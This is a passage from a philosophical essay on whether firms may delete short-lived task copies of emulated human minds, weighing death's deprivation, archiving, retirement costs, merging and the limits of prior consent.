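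The problem-solving copies of Emma are in effect task copies. Bradley and Saad list wrongful destruction among ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. By the later stages she is conscious, on the best evidence available in the story, and thinks at least as well as an ordinary adult. OpenMind still deletes many copies of her and leaves nothing of them behind. Ordinary morality treats destroying a person as a serious wrong to that person unless there is a special excuse, such as having no other means of self-defence. Their charge covers deleted copies in general, and they don't discuss the problem-solving copies separately, but the argument makes no exception for a copy whose employer planned for her to live only a short time.

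OpenMind might claim self-defence, since an emulation with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the copies were too confused to threaten anyone. They compare deleting the capable ones to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody might misuse their abilities, and add that OpenMind knew of the danger when it made the copies. Mara's firm would have an even weaker case. A copy that has read private records could expose them, but so could a human clerk, and we don't normally allow an employer to kill a clerk to prevent that.

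They think OpenMind's most promising defence is that it has treated the copies so badly that ending their lives is a mercy. A company can't use this defence and also claim to have treated the copies well. Mara's firm can't use it because it gives its copy an ordinary working day.

Bradley and Saad object to backups as a remedy because saving more versions of Emma would at best reduce wrongful destruction by increasing *wrongful creation*, their term for making someone as a mere instrument while foreseeing harm to her. They also ask how OpenMind would decide when to make a backup, and what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. Mara's case has a simpler problem, which Aaronson's rule also faced, because a backup from 9:01 lacks the copy's ten hours. Only archiving the copy at 19:01 would preserve the person who did the review.

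Bradley and Saad's argument doesn't require certainty that Emma has moral interests. They think it reasonable to put the chance at 50% or more, and unreasonable on present evidence to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. Suppose a firm accepts only the 1% figure and runs 24 one-hour copies a day on one machine. It deletes 8,760 copies a year, so the expected number of deaths is about 88. But either all the copies have such interests or none do, so the firm would be taking a 1% chance of having killed all 8,760. Bradley and Saad extend the argument to highly capable successors of current AI systems because some of these may also merit moral consideration.

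The weak point is the appeal to ordinary morality. Our judgements about killing come from a world in which nobody leaves a near-duplicate behind, and someone who accepts the forgetting view will say that the duplicate changes the verdict. Bradley and Saad also allow that a person may survive having her memory erased, so they need an answer to the argument that resetting an emulation is equivalent to deleting one of two branches. The charge of wrongful destruction puts the burden of proof on the firm, but it doesn't establish how much the copy loses.

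### How much the copy loses

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known account of that loss in his essay "Death" (1970). He argued that death is bad for a person because it deprives her of the good things she would have had if she had lived longer, not because being dead is unpleasant, since nobody is left to find it so. This is why we think Keats's death at 25 was tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 much less so.

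How much a copy loses by being deleted depends on what would have happened otherwise. A copy that would have run for another fifty good years loses far more than one that would have run for only one more good day. Bradley and Saad apply the same reasoning to Emma and conclude that, her mistreatment aside, her death could be much worse for her than a typical human death, because her hardware might have let her live indefinitely.

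A firm might answer that ten hours is the normal span for a task copy, so the copy loses nothing it could have expected. But Nagel argues in his essay that we miss the goods death takes because life has already made us familiar with them, whereas a mole can't appreciate the sight it lacks. The copy remembers decades of Mara's life, so it knows what fifty years are like.

Jeff McMahan modified the deprivation account in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He describes a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years, but it would also wipe out her memories and radically change her character. Many people would hesitate, even though refusing would mean losing decades of life. McMahan explains this by arguing that the strength of our interest, at a given moment, in a future good depends on how closely we are tied to the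 later self who will enjoy it. He calls this a *time-relative interest*. One can estimate it by multiplying the value of each future day by the strength of those ties, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding up the results.

Suppose the copy's ties to its later self have a full strength of 1 at 19:01 and weaken steadily to 0 over fifty years. Their average strength is then 0.5.

| What the copy would otherwise have had | Loss on Nagel's account | Loss on McMahan's account |
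|---|---|---|
| Fifty more years of running | 18,250 good days | About 9,125 good days |
| One more day, then deletion | 1 good day | Just under 1 good day |
| No existence at all | None; it is ten hours ahead | None; there was no copy yet to have an interest |

McMahan developed his account partly to explain why death might be less bad for a newborn than for a young adult, although the newborn loses more years. A baby with eighty years ahead of it, and ties averaging 0.05, has an interest worth 1,460 days. The copy is only ten hours old, but this doesn't reduce its loss, because it has an adult's memories and plans. Its interest comes out about six times as large as the baby's.

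McMahan's account also affects whether the copy can count Mara's future as its own. If the copy's ties to Mara were nearly as strong as its ties to its own later self, it would lose very little by ending, and the forgetting view would be right. McMahan thought self-interested concern required enough of the same brain to continue supporting consciousness, and the copy shares no hardware with Mara. But an emulation that moved to a new machine would seem to fail this requirement too, and most writers on emulations treat such a move as routine. Someone who relaxes the requirement for the move has to explain why it still holds between the copy and Mara.

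It also matters who chose the alternative. A firm could reduce the deprivation to a minute by setting a timer to delete the copy at 19:02 if the firm hasn't done so at 19:01. Nobody would accept that excuse from a poisoner who had hired a second one to kill the victim a minute later. A fair comparison leaves out the killings the firm itself has planned and asks how long the copy could have continued if the firm had let it. Fifty years is a reasonable figure only if somebody would pay for the hardware or the copy could earn enough to pay for it.

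Shulman and Bostrom address this situation when they describe digital minds that are psychologically mature, newly created, and likely to die soon unless someone subsidizes them. They suggest that such minds might have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives if dying young while others live long is a great deprivation or very unfair. They add that if death is bad in itself, apart from the years it takes away, rapid turnover causes more of this harm per year of life. A human who dies at eighty has one death in eighty years of life, while one-hour copies have 8,760 deaths in every year of life.

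The totals become odd, though. Over fifty years, a machine could run one person continuously or 438,000 people for an hour each. If each of the 438,000 loses fifty years, together they lose 21.9 million years, although the machine could provide only fifty. Each loss can still be real, just as ten patients can each lose a future for lack of the same donated heart. The cases differ because a firm that starts the copies also creates the shortage, whereas nobody created the ten patients knowing there was only one heart.

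### The reply that a short life is better than none

The firm's best reply is in the last row of the table. The firm would never have made the copy without the agreement at 9:00. The copy had ten decent hours, perhaps even enjoyable ones, and the realistic alternative was not existing at all. The firm can therefore argue that the copy has no grounds to complain about an arrangement to which it owes its existence.

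Bradley and Saad consider a version of this in which OpenMind gives Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. They doubt that companies would bother, since most shoppers buy cheap meat when they could pay more for meat from animals that lived well. They also doubt that benefits cancel wrongs of this kind. In an example they quote from Schwitzgebel, I may not punch a colleague in the nose just because I once supported a large pay rise for her, even if the rise did her more good than the punch does harm. They add that benefits to one person don't make up for wrongs to another. I can't repair a theft from you with a generous gift to a stranger. Similarly, the fee that Mara's firm earns from the review and Mara's own long life don't make up for a wrong to the copy, because the copy gets neither.

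Timing also matters. At 9:01 the firm chooses whether to make the copy, and the prospect of ten good hours may justify making it. By 19:01 the copy exists, and the firm chooses whether to end its life or let it continue. The copy has had its ten hours either way. Parents give their child her whole life, but they gain no right to end it when she is ten, even if they would not have had her without planning to do so.

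A defender could say that this splits a single offer in two. If a law forbids deleting copies, firms won't make them, so no copy will be better off. That is true, and it means a ban can't be defended as a favour to the copies it prevents. But the same reply would excuse breeding people for any purpose, provided their lives were at least barely worth living. Most people reject that, so they must already think an arrangement can wrong someone even if she is, on balance, lucky to have been born under it. The reply therefore works better as a defence of making copies than of deleting them.

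### Armstrong's objection and Hanson's answer

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Sandberg's at the Future of Humanity Institute, made the objection on a larger scale. He thought an economy like the one Hanson describes would bring mass death, and he was more troubled by the deaths of workers who had always wanted to live than by those of copies who had agreed to end. At subsistence wages, nobody can save for bad luck, so a worker whose job pays a little less than she expected will lose the hardware she runs on. She can't charge extra to cover the risk, because a rival who doesn't will take the job. If one job in twenty ended this way, only about one worker in a hundred would still be running after ninety jobs. The economy wouldn't shrink, since somebody would copy a survivor to fill each gap, but Armstrong did not think that copying one person made up for killing another.

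Hanson himself predicted that competition would favour emulations who value life even when it is hard or short, so the people who lost their hardware would very much have wanted to keep it.

Hanson answered that almost any competitive future contains a lot of death if death is defined broadly enough. He said this didn't mean that many individuals would feel terror as death approached, because that depends far more on how they think about it. He also said he would welcome a future that added trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. Armstrong replied that he would prefer better lives to more lives, and that he would accept a future without himself or any copy of himself if that were necessary to avoid this one.

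Hanson may well be right about the terror. A copy that has agreed to be deleted, and knows thousands of others who agreed too, might face 19:01 calmly. But someone who dies in her sleep feels no terror either, and on Nagel's account she loses as much as if she had been awake and frightened. Hanson's point about the trillions extends the reply comparing a short life with none to a whole population, and it has the same limits.

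### Partial deaths

Sandberg takes a position between the two views. He told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it always irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. He said emulations could have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", such as when an emulation risks her life, dies, and restarts from a backup without the memories she made since it was saved.

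Schwitzgebel argues that the loss depends on the age of the backup. Shriya's backup was five months old, and he compares her accident to losing a life in a video game and returning to the last save point. If the backup were ten years old, the loss would be much greater. If it came from when she was five, the new Shriya would be nothing like the old one, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. He also imagines a fire in which the crew can save either two humans or two AI persons with backups seven months old, and thinks the crew should probably save the humans.

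Someone who thinks the copy is a person can agree with that. She can believe that the firm kills somebody at 19:01 without thinking it as bad as every other killing. The copy may not suffer, and Mara's friends and clients don't lose her. But the copy's own experience still ends irreversibly, and the question is whether that part of death is also less bad here. Shriya's death at least causes her successor to wake up and take over her home and friends, whereas nobody wakes up because the copy ended, since Mara was already running.

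McMahan distinguishes how bad a death is for the victim from how wrong it is to kill her. He thinks that, other things being equal, killing any person is about equally wrong however much future she had left, so murdering a ninety-year-old is about as wrong as murdering someone younger. If he is right, a firm that proves a copy's death is only partly bad for the copy hasn't yet shown that it may delete the copy.

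### Slow retirement and its cost

People who want to avoid the killing have to propose something else to do with the copy at 19:01. The most generous proposal is to retire it and keep it running slowly, which looks cheap if running costs fall in proportion to speed.

Suppose a firm has enough hardware to run one emulation at full speed. It uses this hardware to run 24 one-hour copies a day, then retires each copy by running it at a thousandth of full speed. A thousand retired copies need as much hardware as one full-speed emulation, and the firm reaches that number in 1,000 ÷ 24 = 41.7 days. After a year it has 8,760 retired copies, which need nearly nine times as much hardware as the working copies.

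This soon cancels the gain from using one-hour copies. In the earlier invented figures, a worker who sleeps and tires produces 4.8 peak hours a day from one slot, while a succession of fresh copies produces 24. After 167 days, the retired copies fill four slots, so the firm gets 24 peak hours from five slots, or 4.8 per slot, the same as from the ordinary worker. Hanson's workaholics produce 9.6, so the advantage over them disappears in about two months.

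| Working life of each copy | Speed in retirement | Time until retired copies fill a second slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | A thousandth of full speed | 42 days |
| 10 hours, like Mara's copy | A thousandth | 417 days |
| 1 hour | A millionth | 114 years |

The slow retirement in the bottom row looks affordable only because the copy experiences less each year. If cost is proportional to speed, a day of experience takes 24 slot-hours at any speed, so fifty years take 438,000 slot-hours, in return for one hour of work. The firm can defer the cost by running the copy slowly, but the copy gets its fifty years only if someone is still paying at the end, which would be 50,000 years from now at a thousandth of human speed. If the hardware lasts a century, the copy will have had about five weeks of experience.

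An emulation that works at a thousand times human speed would run at human speed if slowed to a thousandth of its full speed. Fifty years of retirement would then take fifty years, and a retired copy could talk to biological humans without either having to wait. Sandberg has asked whether emulations have a right to live in real time for this reason, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* But at full speed an hour's work takes 3.6 seconds, so the retired copies fill their second slot after one hour by the clock.

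Sandberg foresaw the same problem with damaged emulations. BioEdge quotes him as saying that if we may not pull the plug on a human in some condition, we may not pull it on an emulation in the same condition, and that this could leave us with many emulation "patients" who need significant resources.

A firm could offer less. Mara's copy might work for ten hours and then have a day to itself at full speed, using 34 slot-hours instead of ten. The copy would surely prefer this to ending at 19:01, but the firm would still be deleting someone, a day later. It would be cheaper to let each copy work longer. If the copy takes the next contract after a night's sleep, and the one after that, its work covers the cost of its hardware and it needs no retirement yet. The firm loses the advantage of always having a fresh worker, which on the earlier figures means giving up 48 minutes of peak work for each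 deletion it avoids.

### Merging the copy back into Mara

Another proposal is to combine the two minds again at 19:01, so that one person remembers both days. AgentME, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, imagined a merger in which the resulting self is made up equally of the copy and the original. The commenter thought that a copy that expected this should have no fear of death and would work as willingly as the original.

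Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive fusion, so on their view a merger might not count as wrongful destruction. It would also save what the copy learned. Mara would know that this client hides penalties in the schedules, because she would remember finding them.

In practice, merging is much harder than copying. An operator can copy an emulation without knowing how it thinks. But by 19:01, the copy and Mara have each been changing for ten hours from the same starting state. A unit of the brain model may have one value in the copy and another in Mara, and averaging the two could spoil both memories. The operator would have to know which differences store the contract review and how to fit them into Mara's brain, which has been busy with something else. That knowledge may not come with the ability to copy.

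Even a perfect merger would crowd Mara's memory. If forty copies each work on a supply contract for eight hours, she gains 320 hours of memories in one evening, nearly all of them about that contract. AgentME anticipated this problem and supposed that, before the merger, someone resets the copy's memory to the moment of copying, much as if the copy had been blackout drunk. The original then already has all the copy's remaining memories.

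For a follower of the forgetting view, this shows how little a merger differs from a deletion. Someone who thinks the copy is a person will object to winding it back, because that step erases everything the copy did and thought. Joining what remains to Mara afterwards preserves nothing she didn't already have. A merger meant to replace deletion therefore has to keep the copy's memories, which is the difficult part, and Mara might not want them.

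### An archive nobody opens

Archiving avoids most of these costs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that a record of a human brain with one byte per connection would take about 100 terabytes. At that size, a slot that produces 24 copies a day would need 876,000 terabytes of storage a year. That is a lot by present standards, but on a medium as compact as DNA it would weigh less than a hundredth of a gram. Copies from one snapshot are also nearly identical, so an operator might store the snapshot once and then only each copy's changes.

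Keeping the archive forever is harder. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, note that anything with a fixed risk of loss in each period will almost certainly be lost eventually. With a 1% risk each year, a single stored file has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a thousand years. Duplicates help if the risks are independent. Two files will both fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average, and three once in a million, provided the keeper replaces each loss promptly. But any fixed number of files will eventually fail together. Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number of duplicates therefore has to keep growing, but only in line with the logarithm of time. Each tenfold increase in the archive's age would require the same number of extra duplicates. The expense is modest, but someone has to be willing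 to keep paying it indefinitely.

Suppose someone does pay, and nobody ever restarts the copy. Has the firm done anything better than delete it?

An archived copy that is never restarted experiences nothing after 19:01, just like a deleted one, and on Nagel's account it loses the same fifty years. Archiving helps the copy only by giving it a chance of being restarted, so its value depends on how likely that is. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will restart the copy and let it live for fifty years, the archive is worth five years of life to it. At 1% it is worth six months. If the firm has a backlog of thousands and no plan or budget to restart any of them, archiving mainly lets the firm avoid the word "deletion" and is worth almost nothing to the copy.

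Doctors could one day face a similar choice with patients. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* discusses ending a dying patient's life and preserving the body at low temperature, in the hope that later doctors could revive and cure them. The paper argues that this differs ethically from euthanasia because it aims to extend the patient's life, so objections to euthanasia should not apply. By the same reasoning, archiving a copy differs from deleting it when the firm is trying to give the copy more life later. The firm could show this by setting aside money for the restart and naming a date or event that would trigger it. Under some assisted dying laws, it matters whether a reasonable alternative exists, and an archive with a funded restart is a much better candidate than one with no plan for a restart.

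The unfunded archive still has some merit, because the firm may be wrong about death or about the copy, and an archive could let someone correct the mistake. If people decide in fifty years that copies like Mara's were persons, they can restart the archived ones but not those the firm erased. This argument requires only some doubt about who is right, and keeping the archive costs little where storage is cheap. The argument is weaker when the copy has learned secrets.

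### A right to leave for good

So far the comparison has assumed that the copy would want to come back, but it may not. A stored copy can't protest, and whoever holds the file decides when it wakes, for how long, and what it wakes to, which might be another thousand contracts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this danger when they discuss legal rights for digital people. They suggest considering a right to exit certain conditions permanently, because it is so easy to "resurrect" someone from a saved copy. This right would forbid anyone to reload a copy that had objected to it. They propose researching this idea, along with an option for digital people to be turned off if they choose, but don't argue for granting every right they list. They also treat it as an open question what counts as death for a mind that can branch and return from storage.

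If the copy has such a right, a firm may not routinely archive it and call this the safe choice. Suppose the copy says at 19:00 that it has finished its work and never wants to run again. Keeping its state anyway risks its being run again against its wishes. The firm also can't justify keeping it as a way to preserve its future, because nobody may lawfully restart it. Deleting the copy would respect its wishes better. The view that each copy is a person therefore allows some deletions, but not those justified only by the firm's convenience and Mara's survival.

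The Gizmodo article's writer had proposed another right in 2010, that nobody may shut down a humanlike emulation against its will. Together, the two rights would let a copy refuse both deletion and archiving, so the copy would make the decision at 19:01. Mara's firm has made no provision for this and intends to rely on her agreement at 9:00 that the copy may be deleted.

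## The view that prior agreement makes the deletion permissible

Even if the copy is a person and the firm kills it at 19:01, the firm can still say in its defence that the copy agreed. The copy remembers saying yes, and nobody tricked or threatened it. A defender of the practice assumes that Mara's yes was also the copy's own, which someone might doubt, and argues that killing someone on these terms wrongs nobody.

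### No wrong to the willing

Lawyers still quote a Roman maxim that nobody wrongs a person who is willing. Without the patient's consent, a surgeon's incision would be a serious assault. Unlike compensation, consent can prevent an act from being a wrong in the first place. If a colleague has agreed to box with me, I may punch him without giving him anything in return. So the firm can accept Bradley and Saad's point that benefits don't make up for a wrong, and still argue that deleting the copy doesn't wrong it if it consented.

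In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her and wrote that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". John Locke had made an exception for killing, because he thought you have no right to commit suicide and so can't give anyone else permission to kill you. Nozick rejected this exception and held that you may let another person do anything to you, unless you have taken on an obligation to a third party not to allow it.

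Vallentyne, in *Libertarianism, Self-Ownership and Consensual Killing*, turns this into a full argument. He starts from self-ownership, the idea that people own themselves as fully as they might own a car, which they may scrap or ask someone else to scrap. Killing someone might violate her rights, but her consent releases the killer from his duty to her, provided it was reasonably free, reflective and well informed. The killing might still violate somebody else's rights, for example if she has children to support or a contract to give a lecture next week. Vallentyne argues that a consensual killing that wrongs no one is never wrong. He doesn't require the person to be ill, which matters here because the copy isn't.

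The rights of third parties are usually the hardest part of such an argument, but they cause little trouble here because Mara is still there to raise her children, pay her debts and give the lecture. On this theory, killing a task copy is easier to justify than killing almost anyone else who asks to be killed.

The theory's implications for the copy's own loss are more controversial. If the copy could have had fifty more good years, the deletion is very bad for it, and it gets nothing in return. Some philosophers think that rights protect a person's interests, and that consenting to a great loss may therefore not remove the wrong. Vallentyne replies that the will of an adult who can choose takes priority over her welfare, even when she chooses badly. Someone who disagrees with him about this will not accept the firm's defence, however carefully the firm obtained the agreement.

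Shulman used a more sympathetic example, a soldier willing to die for her country. He suggested that she might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He was explaining why people might agree to deletion, not arguing that it would be right. A defender can still use the comparison, because we admire the soldier and don't usually accuse her country of murdering her. But an army wants its soldiers to come home, while Mara's firm plans the copy's death for the sake of a supply contract. Soldiers also generally can't resign in the middle of a battle, so anyone who relies on the comparison has to decide whether the copy can back out.

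### Waiving a right and giving it up

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, a lecture published as an article in 1978, Joel Feinberg (1977) drew the distinction that this decision depends on, between giving up your life and giving up your *right* to life. He was answering the argument that if the right to life is inalienable, as the American Declaration of Independence says, nobody can give it away, and so nobody can let a doctor end her life. Someone who *waives* a right releases other people from a duty but keeps the right, while someone who *relinquishes* it no longer has it.

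He illustrated the difference with liberty. A man might lock himself in a room and throw away the key, after arranging for someone to bring him food at 9 a.m. every day. If he changes his mind at 10 a.m., he has to wait twenty-three hours to get out, but he still has his right to liberty. A man who sells himself into slavery for a million dollars, paid to his favourite cause, no longer has that right.

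Feinberg gave three examples involving the right to life. In a living will, a person gives instructions that she can cancel at any time. In an imaginary spring festival, men with knives and bows enter a forest for an hour, during which each may kill the others and nobody can withdraw. In an imaginary contract, a person gives someone else the right to kill her whenever he likes, in exchange for a payment to third parties. The firm's proposal would be a quite different arrangement depending on which example it followed, although Feinberg thought the examples differed only in degree.

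| Feinberg's example | When the person can change her mind | The same terms for Mara's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Living will | At any time | If the copy says no at 19:00, the firm may not delete it |
| Spring festival | When the hour is over | The copy can't refuse before 19:01, but the firm needs its consent if it misses that moment |
| Contract to be killed | Never | The firm may delete the copy whatever it says |

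The living will is the model for a revocable agreement. The agreements in the other two rows can't be revoked at the moment that matters. The festival's players get their rights back after an hour if they survive, but a copy that its firm deletes on schedule never does.

Feinberg favoured the view, which he attributed to the American founders, that people may waive their right to life but cannot relinquish it. On that view, Mara can make only a revocable agreement. He also took seriously the view that a free and well-informed adult can relinquish any right. Even then, he thought, the state might always refuse to enforce the agreement, because it may never have good enough evidence that someone's choice to give up such a right was fully voluntary.

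He also noticed that life differs from liberty and property in that nobody can give it up for a while and then take it back. An emulation could do this if the firm archived it on terms that obliged the firm to restart it later. The copy would then be like the man in the locked room, except that it would not experience the wait.

A clause saying that the copy may refuse also doesn't make an agreement revocable unless the copy knows about the clause and can reach somebody who must act on its answer. If the notes come in early and the firm stops the copy at 18:40 without warning, the copy has no chance to refuse.

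### Which version the economic proposals need

Shulman wrote that many of the productivity gains come from being able to delete emulations "without objections" from them. This requires that copies don't refuse deletion, but they could still have the ability to refuse. If nearly all of them are content to be deleted, a firm can let copies withdraw their agreement and still keep nearly all of the gains.

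The cost depends on how many copies refuse and on what the firm owes them. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a machine that runs 24 one-hour copies a day, one copy in a hundred refuses. If the firm retires those copies at a thousandth of full speed, they need a second machine only after about eleven years. But if it owes each of them fifty years of experience, each refusal takes 438,000 machine-hours. That averages 4,380 machine-hours for every hour of work, which no firm could afford. The revocable version is affordable if refusals are extremely rare, if the firm owes very little to a copy that refuses, or if that copy can earn enough to cover the cost of running it.

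Refusals would probably cluster, because copies from one snapshot are likely to give the same answer when they face the same task. The firm could therefore run a few copies and stop using a snapshot if they refuse. It would then be selecting workers for their willingness, which raises separate doubts.

Jobs that involve secrets or require loyalty are different, because a single refusal can defeat the purpose of the deletions. If a police copy read someone's private records and then refused to be deleted, the police would have to either isolate it permanently or trust it. If the deletions are meant to prevent value drift, the copies that have drifted are the most likely to withdraw their agreement, so employers who allowed withdrawal would delete the loyal copies and keep the drifted ones. Employers would therefore want a binding agreement for these jobs, which is the hardest kind to defend.

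### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a man can't validly sell himself into slavery. He reasoned that we leave people to make their own choices because we value their freedom, and this man would use his freedom once to give up all later use of it. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free not to be free. This was an exception, since he generally opposed stopping adults from harming themselves by a fully voluntary choice, as The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains.

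A defender can reasonably reply that the argument against agreeing to slavery doesn't extend to deletion, although both end all later freedom. A slave goes on living and wanting things that his owner can forbid, whereas someone who dies willingly leaves nobody behind whose wishes are being overridden. If the copy can refuse until the end and doesn't, it remains free for as long as it exists.

The reply fails if the agreement is irrevocable. Suppose the copy says at 18:00 that it wants to live. For the next hour it is a person with a clear wish about the most important matter in its life, and the firm treats that wish as irrelevant because of the agreement made at 9:00. The copy's position is close to that of Mill's slave, though it doesn't last as long.

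Nozick was willing to accept slavery contracts because he believed that a free system would let someone sell himself, and would also let him bind himself never to do so. According to Layman's *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, Nozick later said that he had never been convinced by this view but couldn't see how to avoid it. In reply, Layman suggests that if people own themselves because they are continuously shaping their own lives, the value of that activity counts against any contract that would end it while the person lives on. He claims only that believers in self-ownership can accept this conclusion, not that self-ownership logically requires it.

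Vallentyne faces a different form of the same problem, which is why a person's present stage should speak for her later stages if most of them would object to her choice. He calls this objection deep and troubling and admits that he has no satisfying theoretical reply. He tentatively suggests that the current stage has authority, subject to commitments that earlier stages have made. At 19:00 the current stage is the copy, so it could refuse unless Mara's yes at 9:00 was a commitment and not merely a permission. The suggestion therefore doesn't settle whether the agreement binds, because that depends on which kind of agreement it was.

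Firms need to be able to rely on what people promise, but this rarely requires enforcing promises to the letter. If a singer walks out on a concert, a court may make her pay damages but usually won't make her sing. Mill thought people should perhaps have some freedom to retract any agreement that isn't about money. The firm could therefore let the copy refuse deletion and charge Mara for the cost. Mara would then have a reason not to agree unless she expected the copy to go through with it, and the firm would lose no money if she was wrong.

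### Trading a person for benefits

Making the agreement revocable doesn't answer the philosopher J. David Velleman's objection. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), Velleman recalls that he was about to start a year of chemotherapy when he heard a colleague defend smoking as a choice of pleasure over a longer life. He felt insulted, and in the essay he tries to explain why.

Velleman argues that what is good for a person is worth wanting only for that person's sake. If she didn't matter, it wouldn't matter whether things went well or badly for her. The value of her benefits depends on her own value, much as the value of a means depends on the value of its end, so it is a mistake to weigh one against the other. Velleman follows Kant in calling a person's value *dignity*. In his view, someone who ends her life because she isn't getting enough out of it treats herself as a good to exchange.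 He says people likewise have no right to sell themselves into slavery, even at a price that would leave them better off.

Velleman allows that death can sometimes respect a person's dignity. Pain may become so unbearable that a patient can no longer choose any aim except relief, and by then it has destroyed much of what makes up the patient's dignity. Mara's copy, by contrast, is lucid and comfortable at 19:01, and the firm ends its life to free a processor. Even the smoker enjoyed his own cigarettes, whereas the deletion benefits other people rather than the copy.

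A defender of this view can cite the philosopher Frances Kamm, whom Velleman quotes and criticizes. Kamm holds that the right to life gives a patient a protected option to live or die. A patient who chooses death waives the right and releases others from their duty. Velleman answers that options are worth protecting only for the sake of the person who has them, so that person's existence can't be just another of her options. Feinberg's later work supports Kamm. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes his view that the life a rash person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else". Vallentyne would add that a value that isn't a value for anybody is mysterious, and that he can't see whom the willing person has wronged.

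A simpler reply for patients is that someone who cares about a dying friend may want her suffering to end for her own sake, without treating her value as something to be traded. The firm can't use this reply, because ending does the copy no good. It would do better to argue that the copy is giving up its life for others. Velleman objects to people dying to gain benefits or avoid harms, and a woman who dies saving a child isn't making that trade. A similar defence might cover a copy that ends so that a treaty holds, but it is harder to apply to one that ends so that a contract review costs less.

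Velleman also doesn't think that we may always stop people from acting wrongly. He doesn't snatch cigarettes out of people's mouths, for example. But he thinks it is wrong to help someone violate her own dignity, and Mara's firm does more than help.

### The rule that a victim can't consent to murder

Criminal courts generally reject the maxim that no wrong is done to the willing when the charge is murder. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* lists laws that restrict people for their own good, including the rules that a victim's consent is no defence to murder or assault and that courts won't uphold a contract for perpetual servitude. Some legal systems reduce the penalty when the victim asked to die. In Germany, killing someone at her express and earnest request is a separate crime with a much lighter sentence than murder. If a court treated Mara's copy as a person, her signature at 9:00 would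 probably not protect the firm.

The defender can say that the rule exists for practical reasons that don't apply to copies. A dead victim can't testify, so any murderer could claim that she had asked him to do it, but the firm could record the copy's agreement and its last words. Feinberg thought a state could ban his spring festival without denying that people's lives are their own, because the killings would leave widows and orphans and because social pressure would make it doubtful that the players had really volunteered. Task copies leave no widows or orphans, but a worker on subsistence wages may well be under pressure to agree.

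The defender can also point out that the rule already has exceptions. In *Assisted Suicide, Voluntary Euthanasia, and the Right to Life*, Benatar describes help with dying as one of the few important freedoms that most liberal democracies still withhold. More of them have allowed it since he wrote. But legislators made these exceptions for particular patients under particular safeguards. They didn't adopt the general principle the firm needs, that consent excuses killing. Velleman thinks they were right to be careful, because a law on killing, unlike a law on mountaineering, unavoidably expresses how a society values persons.

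### When being asked does harm

So far, the best arrangement seems to be for the firm to make the agreement revocable and ask the copy at 19:00 whether it would like to continue. Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* (1992) gives a reason to worry about asking at all.

Velleman argues that offering patients the choice to die can harm them, even supposing they never make mistakes about whether to die. He takes the general point from the economist Thomas Schelling and from Gerald Dworkin. A night cashier is better off if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Someone who gets an unwelcome dinner invitation can no longer stay at home without having refused it.

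People don't normally have to explain why they are still alive, just as they don't have to explain how they spend the evening before the invitation arrives. Velleman argues that once a patient has the option of euthanasia, others will see her survival as her choice and may expect her to justify it. These are often relatives who bear the cost of her care, and she can guess what they are thinking even if they say nothing. She may reasonably conclude that she is now better off dying, although she would have been better off still without the choice. Velleman compares this to duelling, where a man loses his honour if he declines a challenge, so a ban on duels protects him from having to decline.

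Suppose that at 19:00 the firm asks the copy whether it wants to continue, and adds that Mara will pay. Mara's wage barely covers the cost of running her at full speed, so if the copy stays, they will have to share her hardware and each run at half speed. Unlike Velleman's patient, who has to guess what her family thinks, the copy knows Mara's budget and plans as well as she does. It also remembers telling the firm that it would end. To say yes, it has to break its word, take half of what Mara lives on, and keep justifying this to the person whose good opinion probably matters to it most. The copy might sincerely decline and still have preferred to continue if it hadn't needed to justify doing so.

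The firm should still ask the copy, because it will delete a copy it doesn't ask, whereas a patient whom nobody asks goes on living. Not asking would spare the copy only an awkward conversation. To give the copy the protection that Velleman wants for patients, the firm would have to make continuing the default.

Velleman concedes that he would set these harms aside if people had a moral right to end their lives. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, for example, and he thinks we must accept that some will feel pressure to use it. A follower of Nozick, who believes people do have a right to end their lives, can therefore accept everything Velleman says about pressure and still insist that Mara be free to make the agreement. The firm should still reduce the pressure where it can. It could set money aside before it starts the copy, so that continuing costs Mara nothing, and let the copy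 run on after 19:01 unless it asks to end. The firm would then have to fund every copy it starts, including those that would have been content to stop.

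## The view that a willingness selected or designed for the job is not enough

Suppose Mara's firm takes every precaution against pressure, and at 19:00 the copy, calm and well informed, still asks to be deleted. If consent makes deletion permissible, the firm may go ahead. Some philosophers would first ask how the copy came to want this. If the firm searched until it found someone who would agree, or adjusted her mind until she did, they doubt that her consent justifies much, however sincere it is.

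### Three ways to get a willing worker

The firm could interview a thousand lawyers, then scan and emulate the one who doesn't mind the terms. This selection changes nobody's mind, so the chosen lawyer's willingness is as much her own as it was before the firm met her. Similarly, auditions explain why all of an orchestra's members play well, but they aren't how the members learned to play.

The agreement of Mara's copies is very weak evidence that the terms are acceptable. If 999 of the thousand lawyers were appalled, the one who accepted could still supply copies for the whole sector, and anyone who polled those copies would find unanimous approval. A firm can also choose among moments in one person's life. If it saves Mara's state every five minutes for 16 waking hours a day, it will have about 70,000 snapshots after a year. She might agree in only one of them, taken on an unusually reckless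 afternoon, and the firm could start every copy from it.

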